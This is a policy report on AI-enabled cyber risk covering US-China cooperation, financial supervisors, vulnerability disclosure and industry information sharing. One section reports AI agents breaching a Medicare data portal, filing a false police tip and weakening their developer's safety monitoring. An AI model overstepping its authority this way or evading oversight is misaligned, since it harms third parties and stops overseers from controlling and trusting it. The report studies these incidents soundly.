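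There is a security case for this. Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centres. A similar slowdown across the industry could give defenders more time than the four to seven months that AISI estimated in July.

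The rule also makes China less likely to help. Its government has reason to suspect that American safety proposals are another way of slowing Chinese AI, and the timing in Shenzhen can't have eased that suspicion. China may also see less point in restricting its own models when the United States is restricting them anyway. The rule's benefit may not last either. AsiaOne reported that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was building its own chip industry, though Bessent thought that industry was "probably many years behind".

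So the United States has to weigh a delay it can impose alone against cooperation that China might never have given. On the evidence so far, the delay looks more certain, but once capable models are widely available, it will matter more whether China arrests the people who misuse them.

The presidents expect to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs the main unfinished business.

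### Could the two cooperate against criminals and terrorists?

Experts from both countries had considered this question before the September summit. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security. Four participants wrote essays on whether their governments could act together against misuse of AI by non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists.

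The American authors start from a shared interest. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, argues that both countries want to protect their infrastructure and that most of the best models come from one or the other. He makes three proposals:

- common guidelines on what models should refuse, so that attackers can't simply pick the country with the laxer models
- shared information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of what they asked for
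- emergency hotlines, so that a group disguising the origin of an attack can't start a conflict between the two

Chan considers biological weapons particularly worrying because AI could guide untrained people through steps that once required an expert. He notes that the two countries have already worked together on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, but only to a limited degree.

His colleague O'Hanlon supports these ideas but is less hopeful. Laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive buildings that make nuclear weapons programmes easier to monitor, and countries have never agreed on a way to verify the treaty against biological weapons. He suggests screening the customers of companies that make DNA to order, but doubts that any such measure will be enough while the great powers direct the same technologies against each other. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a political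 settlement, which is a far bigger task than the one he set out to discuss but follows from his argument that rivalry is the underlying problem.

The Chinese authors also favour cooperation, with conditions. Qi wants it to focus on specific dangers, such as attacks on hospitals or banks, and to grow through small steps like technical exchanges between regulators. He says it must also leave room for economic development, because broad limits on the spread of AI could hold back legitimate innovation and make it harder for poorer countries to catch up. He therefore asks for help with enforcement instead of "technological exclusion". He adds that agreements between states won't be enough, because companies and researchers control much of the technology.

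Zheng thinks the two countries can't solve the problem alone, since attackers will move to whichever system has the weakest rules. He says the aim is to keep the most dangerous abilities away from non-state actors, without either country restraining the other's AI development. He says the governments' first official AI meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved nothing substantive, and he calls their agreement later that year to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons "largely symbolic". He would still build on that agreement, first with shared red lines for AI and then through the UN panel and the Global Dialogue.

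The two pairs agree on a good deal, perhaps because they had been meeting for years. The sharpest conflict is between the Chinese conditions and American policy, because the chip rule restrains China's AI development. Qi would presumably call that exclusion.

The hotline has come closest to being adopted of Chan's proposals, since the governments agreed in September to set up something similar. The guidelines would work best for closed models, whose developers can enforce them, and less well for Chinese open-weight models.

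Sharing information helps only if the other government acts on it, and China did not act when governments gave it details of suspected North Korean launderers. China has a strategic interest in North Korea that it doesn't have in an ordinary ransomware gang, so cooperation may work better against criminals who attack both China and the country sharing the information. But a hacker can work for a criminal group one month and a spy agency the next, and then neither government can be sure that the hacker is a common enemy.

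### What else keeps the terms loose

Secrecy is an obstacle even when two governments mean well. A government has to reveal something about what it can detect when it reports an attack through the incident channel, and it may have to reveal what its spies already know when it asks about a particular model or hacking group. The Paris Call covers only non-sensitive findings, and the Council of Europe convention exempts national security. Both avoid the difficulty by leaving out the information other countries most want, and let each government decide what to withhold. Stricter terms would run into the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections good enough to catch cheating also expose the state that allows them.

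Governments also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Bessent worries about Chinese models, while Xi worries that humans will lose control of AI. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Guterres's list for the Security Council included AI that picks targets in war, AI in nuclear command systems and the spread of falsehoods. If a gang in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to rob an American bank, American officials might blame the model's release while Chinese officials might blame the gang, and each side would then expect the other to act.

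Another dispute is over who gains from safety rules. The heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose the slowdown that some leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing and powers to block risky training in November, the presidential adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported. He meant that leading companies were asking for rules that would hurt their competitors more than themselves.

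The accusation has some merit, because a large company can afford audits and lawyers that a small one can't. But Nvidia earns more when everyone trains bigger models, so the opponents have interests of their own. The accusation also doesn't fit the Paris Call very well, because smaller developers such as Cohere, Black Forest Labs and Mistral signed it, as did Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. They might have refused if the terms had been stricter. The US administration prefers agreements with American companies, such as the voluntary accord that several signed in September.

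Countries without an AI industry complain that others write the rules. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley argued that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. In the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, they also asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in those countries' AI capacity.

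These requests concern access more than security, but a government that can't test a model or investigate a hack makes other countries less secure too. The American order of June 2026, which cut even close allies off from the newest models, gave such governments a reason to ask for access before promising anything. The Global Dialogue at least includes them all, and Sierra Leone's signature on the Paris Call suggests some interest in security among countries that don't build the models.

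### The case for agreements that don't bind

One advantage of voluntary agreements is speed. Officials can revise a testing standard in weeks, while the UN took about five years to adopt a cybercrime convention after deciding to negotiate one. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would double about 13 times in that period, so a treaty that specified which abilities were dangerous would be out of date by the time it took effect.

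Companies can also sign a declaration without waiting for legislation, as OpenAI and Mistral did in Paris. Governments that would reject a binding agreement may still take part in a non-binding one. Bessent joined the Paris discussions although his government signed nothing, and the American institute tests models alongside the British one.

Loose agreements can also be enough in a stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. The Paris Call would be useful even if it produced only a common way to classify incidents and a list of contacts, although its signatories have set no deadline for either.

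Voluntary promises are much weaker where a party would gain by breaking them. Even there, they can help bring about binding rules, because governments find it easier to write a rule into law once their experts agree on how to test for compliance. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which has signed the Paris Call. But G20 declarations aren't binding either, so the standards would still depend on each country's laws.

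## What can financial regulators do together, and where does their authority end?

Both the United States and China belong to the G20's Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, is also the governor of the Bank of England. China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, spoke at the FSB's November 2026 meeting in Basel and met Bailey separately, according to 每日经济新闻's *财政部副部长廖岷出席金融稳定理事会全体会议* (2026).

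Many of these authorities can also inspect a firm and order it to change, a power that the Paris Call gives nobody. They have this power over banks, insurers and payment systems, but almost none over the companies that build AI models.

### How a cyberattack becomes a financial crisis

A bank can usually absorb the loss from a single robbery. In a financial crisis, many firms fail at once, or enough customers fear that they will. Shared technology makes simultaneous failures much more likely. Suppose 20 banks each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given month. If the outages are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have one in the same month is less than one in a hundred trillion. If all 20 depend on one cloud provider with the same 1% chance of failing, they all go down together about once every eight years, even though the average number of bank outages is the same.

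Real banks are somewhere in between, but the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes heavy reliance on "a small cluster" of outside providers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved.

An outage at one bank can spread because banks constantly pay each other, and a bank that can't send money leaves others short of funds they had planned to pass on. Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026) reports that the scenarios European officials consider include coordinated attacks on payment and settlement systems and a gradual loss of confidence in smaller institutions, with false rumours making either one worse. A central bank can lend to a bank that runs out of cash, but a loan doesn't restore corrupted account records. If customers can't see their balances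 for several days, they may start withdrawing money from healthy banks too.

Defenders can also cause the disruption themselves. Researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and banks test each patch before installing it. According to the ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026), if AI finds too many serious flaws at once, banks must either leave some of them open or test patches less thoroughly and risk an outage. Waiting to install a patch is dangerous because attackers can study it to work out which flaw it fixes, according to a central bank speech published by the BIS. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) told a parliamentary committee that the volume of patching could become a systemic risk even if nobody used the models maliciously. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 23,019 possible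 flaws in open-source software alone.

No cyberattack has yet caused a financial crisis, so this chain of events is still hypothetical. In July Bailey also noted evidence that the best models struggled to work reliably and covertly in demanding real-world conditions. That evidence is less reassuring now that OpenAI's newest models have solved AISI's hardest test network, although no security staff were watching it. In late November the Bank of England judged in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat to financial stability.

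### Warnings, deadlines and tests

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ESRB expects AI to strengthen defences eventually but to favour attackers in the short to medium term. It says there is currently "no fully effective mitigation framework" for attacks that hit many institutions at once. It also wants European institutions to have timely access to new models. However, an ESRB warning has limited force because, unlike a formal recommendation, it doesn't require the authorities that receive it to act or explain why they haven't.

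The European Central Bank (ECB) can do more because it directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. In July it told their chief executives to draw up plans against AI-enabled attacks by 31 October, starting with systems exposed to the internet. At the time, eurozone banks could not use restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). They therefore had to plan for tools they couldn't test on their own systems.

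In 2024, before these models existed, the ECB tested how well 109 banks could recover from a cyberattack. In the scenario, an attack had got past every preventive measure and badly damaged the databases of a bank's core systems. All 109 banks had to explain how they would respond, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery exercise. The ECB found that banks had response and recovery plans but still needed to improve them. The scenario remains relevant because it applies whether a person or an AI model broke in. But the exercise measured how well each bank could recover, and a bank that recovers well alone might do worse if dozens of others needed the same suppliers and specialists in the same week.

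Bailey expects the Bank of England's system-wide tests to put more weight on disruption that hits many firms or their shared suppliers at once. The Bank is also considering whether some vital systems need stronger ways to recover. One option is a "bare metal rebuild", which means reinstalling everything on wiped machines in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that would provide minimal service while the main system is down.

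### What the FSB asked for

On 31 August the FSB published a letter from Bailey to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey (2026) warned that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk and undermine confidence across markets. He asked countries to prioritise the safe release of models. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey also asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption.

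Martin calls AI-driven cyber risk the most immediate concern facing the global financial system. The FSB (2026) makes a narrower claim in its summary, that cyber risk is the most immediate of the concerns frontier AI raises. Bailey was also worried about investors' growing use of borrowed money. The FSB promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

In October Bailey wrote to the G20 again, mainly to introduce several finished reports (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*). One set out 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI, which the United States had requested as G20 president. Some concern governance, such as making the board match AI use to the risks it is willing to take and giving named people clear responsibilities. The others cover the life of an AI system, including risk assessment for each use, data management,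 explaining the system's decisions, human oversight, cyber defence and dependence on outside AI providers. Firms should "consider" the practices (Hodge, 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*), which makes them a mild form of soft law.

The practices are mostly about how banks use AI themselves. According to Bailey's description of the draft, one of the twelve covers cyber risk and draws on early lessons from frontier models. This is useful because an AI agent with access to a bank's payment system gives attackers something new to target. But a bank that follows all twelve could still be attacked with a model it has never bought.

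The FSB's next steps are less definite. At the November meeting, members agreed that advanced AI models had raised the risks to the financial system, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). They discussed further work on keeping critical systems running and on AI-related fraud, and whether to update the FSB's older guidance. AI is one of four priorities for 2027, but the FSB will not publish its work plan until early that year. Members were also worried about the debt companies are taking on to build AI, which is a different danger. The FSB got around the American insistence on the term "super intelligence" by adding a note to its statement that members use different names for AI, including that one.

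### Where supervisors agree and differ

Crisanto and colleagues compared how authorities in eleven jurisdictions responded to Mythos Preview, counting the EU separately from Germany and Spain. They found that the authorities broadly agreed on goals but chose quite different means. Authorities want boards to take charge of cyber risk, banks to patch faster and recover sooner, and everyone to pay more attention to shared suppliers. None of them created separate cyber rules for AI.

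| Authority | What it did | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | Wrote to bank chief executives | A deadline for action plans |
| Germany's BaFin | Created a new supervisory division | Short, targeted IT inspections |
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Issued a circular and set up a task force | A new framework for testing recovery |
| Japan's financial regulator and central bank | Sent banks a formal request | Short-term measures, alongside a public-private working group |
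| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Set up a joint task force with the banking association | Sharing ways to use AI for defence |
| Australia's APRA and ASIC | Published letters and held industry meetings | APRA's warning about sovereign access risk |
| British authorities | Issued a joint statement | Industry guidance that expects fixes in days or hours instead of weeks |
| US Federal Reserve | Gave a speech and testified to Congress | Flexibility for banks, and a review of existing rules |

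German banks can expect inspections, while the only Federal Reserve responses in the comparison are a speech and testimony. This difference partly reflects national styles of supervision. The US administration has also created a clearing house, Gold Eagle, to coordinate efforts to find and patch flaws across critical infrastructure. But an international bank could still face a firm deadline in Frankfurt and only a request for comments in Washington.

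The comparison covers what authorities asked for but doesn't measure whether banks now patch faster. The most relevant evidence it cites is a British review of several firms, which found that the discovery of flaws was accelerating faster than firms' ability to respond. The comparison also leaves out mainland China, India and Brazil, so the agreement it finds may be narrower than it looks.

### Is it enough to apply the old rules faster?

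Crisanto and colleagues argue that supervisors should enforce existing rules with more urgency instead of writing new ones. Attackers still mostly use familiar methods. In one industry study they cite, 31% of breaches began with an unpatched flaw and 13% with stolen login details, and rules for banks already cover both. International standards also require banks to identify their critical operations and plan for disruption from any cause. Crisanto and colleagues would add some requirements for banks that use AI agents, such as activity logs, human approval for important actions and a reliable way to stop an agent. Supervisors can also enforce existing rules immediately, while new ones could take years.

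The main objection to these measures is that they make the targets harder to attack but don't address the source of the risk. Bank supervisors don't decide which models developers release, how strong the safeguards are or whether the trained parameters become public. Banks also can't install a patch until someone has written it. Crisanto and colleagues themselves cite Anthropic's report that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. That share has presumably fallen since, but banks can't reduce it by installing patches faster.

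Bailey seems to accept the objection, since he has asked governments to deal with model releases and wants more international coordination on testing models before release. The ESRB also thinks that institutions can't defend themselves adequately without the involvement of AI developers and software makers. Crisanto and colleagues make a good case for how supervisors should use their existing powers, but it doesn't follow that those powers are enough. Investing in recovery is probably the safest choice under either view, because a bank that can rebuild its systems in a day is better off whichever model the attacker used.

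### Reaching the technology suppliers

Supervisors have gained some power over the companies that banks depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets three EU financial regulators jointly name critical technology suppliers and supervise them directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025).

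The EU regulators can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. They can't force a supplier to follow a recommendation, but national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of that supplier. This is hard to do when the supplier is a cloud provider that many banks can't quickly replace.

Under Britain's newer version, financial regulators began overseeing Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle on 13 July 2026, after the Treasury designated them as critical third parties (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The four companies must follow six general rules similar to the principles that apply to financial firms (Pinsent Masons, *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*).

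Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 19 firms the EU designated or the four Britain designated. The two regimes reach AI indirectly, because the designated cloud companies sell access to other developers' models, and Google and Microsoft also build their own. But regulators oversee these companies as suppliers to the financial sector, and the firms designated in Britain are regional subsidiaries. The parent companies in the United States decide whether to release a new model, and financial regulators in London or Frankfurt have no say in that decision.

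The British Treasury could designate an AI developer if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. Designation would help if the service broke down, but it would do much less against attackers, because a criminal can use a model against a bank that has never been the developer's customer. It also couldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

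The EU regulates the developers of the most capable models through its AI Act, but the European Commission's AI Office is responsible for that, so financial supervisors have to persuade another authority to act. The Commission plans to have its own capacity to evaluate models, including their cyber abilities, in 2027.

### Limits among the authorities themselves

Even within finance, the FSB can't compel its members, because its charter creates no legal obligations. In November 2025 Bailey told G20 leaders about significant gaps in carrying out agreed reforms, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB Chair issues letter to G20 leaders on priorities for financial stability* (2025). Countries had not fully or consistently applied even Basel III, the bank safety standards that followed the 2008 crisis. An FSB review in October 2025 also found serious gaps and inconsistencies in countries' rules for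 stablecoins, which North Korean arms dealers increasingly use for payment. The same governments would have to put any standards on AI-enabled threats into practice.

Secrecy limits what supervisors can tell each other and the public. Bailey gave the parliamentary committee only an overall assessment, because information about individual firms' defences is confidential. A list of poorly defended banks would help attackers and might start a run on those banks. But confidentiality also means a supervisor who finds a weakness at one bank can't simply describe the case to its competitors, and outsiders can't check official assurances. When a writer in the Daily Mail called the Bank of England's own defences unsophisticated, Bailey (2026) replied in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that this was "totally wrong" but did not discuss the defences in detail, for security reasons.

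Cyber agencies and financial authorities often have separate channels for incidents. The EU's framework for coordinating its response to a major cross-border attack on the financial sector connects financial authorities with one another. An FSB review recommended that Spain create a single national channel for reporting incidents. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre shares intelligence with the Bank of England and the Treasury. But when the parliamentary committee asked who led on financial services, Bailey described cyber resilience as a "shared responsibility" of regulators, government and security agencies. Sharing responsibility may work well for writing guidance, but it could be slow if an attack spreads in minutes and somebody has to decide whether to shut down a payment system.

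Banks also need electricity and telephone networks, which financial regulators don't supervise. The G7 has a group of cyber experts, led jointly by the Bank of England and the US Treasury, that plans to expand its work on AI considerably. China is not in the G7, so it has no seat in that group.

Many countries lie outside the main bodies. The FSB has 24 member jurisdictions and consults about 70 others through regional groups, according to its statement on the June meeting (FSB 2026), which leaves roughly half of the world's countries with no formal link to it. Many countries also still have no rules for deploying advanced models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. Banks in those countries can use the same software and cloud providers as banks in London or New York, and exchange payments with them every day.

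## Why do companies hold back information that others need?

Financial supervisors can make a bank report an incident, but they have little power over software makers and AI developers, which hold much of the information about AI-enabled threats. These companies share a fair amount voluntarily but also withhold a lot, sometimes for good reasons. Their reasons depend on the kind of information they hold.

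| Information | Who gains if the company shares it | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Everyone who runs the software, once there is a patch | Helping attackers before the patch is ready |
| Attackers' accounts and methods | Other developers, banks and police who may face the same people | Privacy claims, accusing an innocent customer, showing attackers how it detects them |
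| Incidents caused by its own models | The victims, then developers of similar models | Lawsuits, prosecution, bad publicity |
| Test results before release | Governments and defenders, who get time to prepare | Lost trade secrets, a delayed launch, a guide for attackers |

Attackers' methods are probably the easiest of these to share. Crisanto and colleagues describe how Anthropic matched 13,873 actions by 832 accounts it had banned to 482 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers work. Data like this identifies nobody and reveals few secrets. However, the catalogue does not yet cover some of the behaviour that distinguishes the most dangerous attackers, such as having an AI agent run a whole attack.

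Customers' names are harder to share. If two developers agreed to refuse the same customer, a court might consider it an illegal boycott by competitors, and a security researcher banned by mistake could lose access to both companies' models.

*Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that existing disclosure procedures often don't suit AI flaws, such as ways around a model's safeguards. The procedures are designed for flaws that one maker can fix, but some attacks can be adapted to work on several companies' models.

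### Thousands of flaws that nobody can publish yet

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software tell its maker privately, so that a fix is ready before the flaw becomes public. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. They usually publish 90 days after telling the maker, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic follows this convention for the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

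Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

- 37,966 possible flaws found
- 6,376 of them checked by outside security firms, which confirmed 6,009 as real
- 5,087 flaws reported to the maintainers of 680 projects, most of them without an outside check
- 629 flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows

Maintainers knew about almost 4,500 flaws that, as far as Anthropic knew, they had not fixed. Publishing the details would give attackers a list of targets. Anthropic had not yet reported other confirmed flaws to anyone, because it and the security firms lacked the staff to write them up.

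Maintainers' limited time is the bottleneck in fixing flaws. In May, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) suggests a polite holding reply for maintainers who work in their spare time.

The number of possible flaws grew by about 15,000 between 22 May and 2 November, or roughly 91 a day, though the later total also counts flaws found by other Claude models. Even if maintainers had made all 629 patches in that period, they would have averaged fewer than four a day. At that pace, they would need more than three years to fix the flaws already reported to them. The true patching rate is probably somewhat higher, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

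Companies fix their own code much faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to read a report first. In three weeks, business customers used one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Paying maintainers, or sending them a tested patch with the report, might therefore do more good than finding more flaws.

Secrecy makes it harder for the software's users to protect themselves. A bank that runs one of the 680 projects can't isolate the vulnerable system or watch it more closely, because it doesn't know which one it is. The protection secrecy provides also weakens over time, since attackers with a similar model can find the same flaws.

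Anthropic partly addresses the suspicion that it might hide or invent findings by publishing a ledger of hashes, which are short codes computed from the details of each flaw. Nobody can work out a flaw from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders have to trust them unless they saved an earlier copy. The ledger makes Anthropic more accountable, but the bank can't use it to learn about a flaw before the details are published.

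### How word of the PHP flaws got out

In October 2026 a secret of this kind leaked. It concerned PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) reports that researchers had worried about a theoretical weakness in PHP since 2024 but couldn't see how anyone would exploit it. Then researchers using OpenAI's models found a way, identifying two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password.

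The PHP team planned to publish the flaws and the patches together at 2pm GMT on 21 October. The day before, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' identification numbers and claimed to know how severe they were and which versions they affected. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) notes that even such limited details can help attackers work out where to look. The post wrongly gave the date as 22 October and overstated the severity score.

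The PHP team confirmed that patches were coming and said it might release them early if the details became public or attacks began. British and EU cyber agencies told organisations to get ready. The EU's response team added that anyone who couldn't patch immediately should consider taking exposed systems off the public internet until a fix was available.

Engineers had to choose between an outage and a risk they couldn't yet measure, and the operators of some large sites did limit access. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* also lists the Internet Archive among the sites affected.

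The patches came out on 21 October as planned, but some attackers may have acted first. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days earlier, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That was about three days before the forum post, so either word had already spread privately or somebody had found the flaws independently. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before the patches.

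The damage seems to have been limited. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks. The next day the US government gave its agencies until Thursday to fix their systems, and the extent of successful attacks was still unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*).

Secrecy worked well enough here, mainly because the patches were almost ready when it failed. A leak a month earlier could have been far worse. The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of organisations that know about a flaw. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of leaking it in any week, independently of the others. If five organisations know, the chance of a leak within four weeks is about 18%. If 50 know, it is about 87%. This is a reason not to warn every bank and government in advance, and to keep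 the period of secrecy short.

### Two incidents that authorities heard about late

That argument doesn't apply to incidents caused by a company's own models. The victim usually needs to know at once, and a private warning to one victim does little to help attackers.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

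In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did no harm, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". On 9 October Anthropic published an account of this and other unintended actions during its tests and internal use. Some of these actions involved US government websites. The company called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

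These delays can happen because a company knows about an incident and stays silent, or because it has not noticed the incident, and the two causes need different remedies. The Philadelphia police complained about both detection and reporting. A legal deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not shorten the time before discovery, and might give the company a reason not to look for incidents thoroughly. Detection could also get harder. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. It said this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News.

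Data-protection law leaves a gap here. The EU's GDPR, for example, requires the organisation that held the data to report a breach, normally within 72 hours of learning about it. In a case like the Australian one, the body that runs the portal would have to report. The AI developer is in the intruder's position, and lawmakers don't usually expect intruders to report themselves. Its lawyers may well advise it to say little, since a report could be used as evidence that the company had entered someone's computer without permission.

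Publishing incidents also puts a company at a disadvantage. Anyone who counts published incidents will rank OpenAI and Anthropic as more dangerous than a rival that has published none, whether or not the rival's agents behave better. Requiring every developer to report incidents would remove this disadvantage.

### Who sees the test results

Governments learn about some dangers before a model is released, because developers let bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test it. Other researchers have much less access. The Paris Peace Forum and the French group CeSIA consulted researchers and funders in ten countries for *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), which finds that these researchers depend on access that developers can withdraw. A researcher who needs the next model may hesitate to embarrass the company that provides it.

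Researchers also find it hard to compare results, because teams use different tests and a model tends to do better when the tester can pay for more computing. A poorly funded institute may therefore report that a model is safer than it is. The Forum and CeSIA want more money for this kind of research, so they have an interest in describing the gap as large, but the point about computing is hard to dispute.

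Governments also withhold information. Under the US executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency measures frontier models' cyber abilities in a classified process and shares the findings only as appropriate. Some secrecy makes sense, because an enemy could use a detailed result to decide which model to steal. An overall score is much less sensitive, and Britain's institute publishes many of its scores without apparent harm.

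### What sharing bodies can and can't do

Companies have formed groups to make sharing safer. The best known in finance is the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), founded in 1999. Banks, insurers and payment firms pay to join. A member that spots an attack can report the details anonymously, and the centre passes them on to the other members. Members mark how widely each item may be shared, from only the people present to the general public.

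Participants say this works, often citing the attacks that disrupted American banks' websites in 2012 and 2013, when the first banks hit could warn the others. Independent evidence is scarce, because an attack that a warning prevented leaves little trace. The centre is also built around financial firms, so its members know a lot about attacks on banks and much less about what attackers asked an AI model to do.

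A member can also read everyone else's warnings and contribute nothing. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a similar body for security companies, deals with this by requiring each member to share a minimum amount.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Members must develop frontier models and show a commitment to safety. In 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about model flaws, threats and dangerous new abilities. The exchanges are private, which protects members' secrets but keeps outsiders from judging the results.

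The dispute over Fable 5 suggests one weakness of the Forum. Amazon and Anthropic are both members, yet Amazon's warning about the bypass still ended in a government order. Passing on a warning doesn't settle how serious the problem is, and the Forum can't order a member to act. It also has no Chinese members, although Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, has had more visible results. When one member finds a terrorist video, it adds a hash of the video to a shared database so that other members can look for matching copies. Members exchange only the hashes, which reduces the privacy and legal risks. To join, a company must ban terrorist content, let users report it and publish regular reports on what it removes.

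After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, members shared hashes of more than 800 versions of the video. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies in the first day, blocking 1.2 million of them during upload. The other 300,000 or so appeared on the site before they were removed, partly because people kept editing the video to avoid a match. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the database contains lawful material, such as news footage, that members remove by mistake.

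AI developers could copy the idea only in part. Hashes work well for a stolen file or a known piece of malicious code, but they work badly for chatbot requests because an attacker can rephrase the same request in many ways.

### A US law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields American companies from lawsuits, including under competition law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, adds that the act protects confidentiality and limits what regulators can do with the information.

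The protection has limits that matter for AI. The act does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, so a shared blacklist of users would be risky. It covers cyber threats but not help with biological weapons. Its definitions also exclude foreign governments from the recipients it covers, so an American developer that warns the Australian government about an attack can't rely on the act as it could when warning the US government.

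Even this protection is uncertain. The act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since kept it going with short extensions, though it has lapsed several times. The latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced a bill that would extend it to 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

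Few people in Washington oppose the law itself. The Trump administration wants to renew it for several years, and banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and will support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He loses the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. His expected successor, Maggie Hassan, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, so a long renewal looks more likely in 2027.

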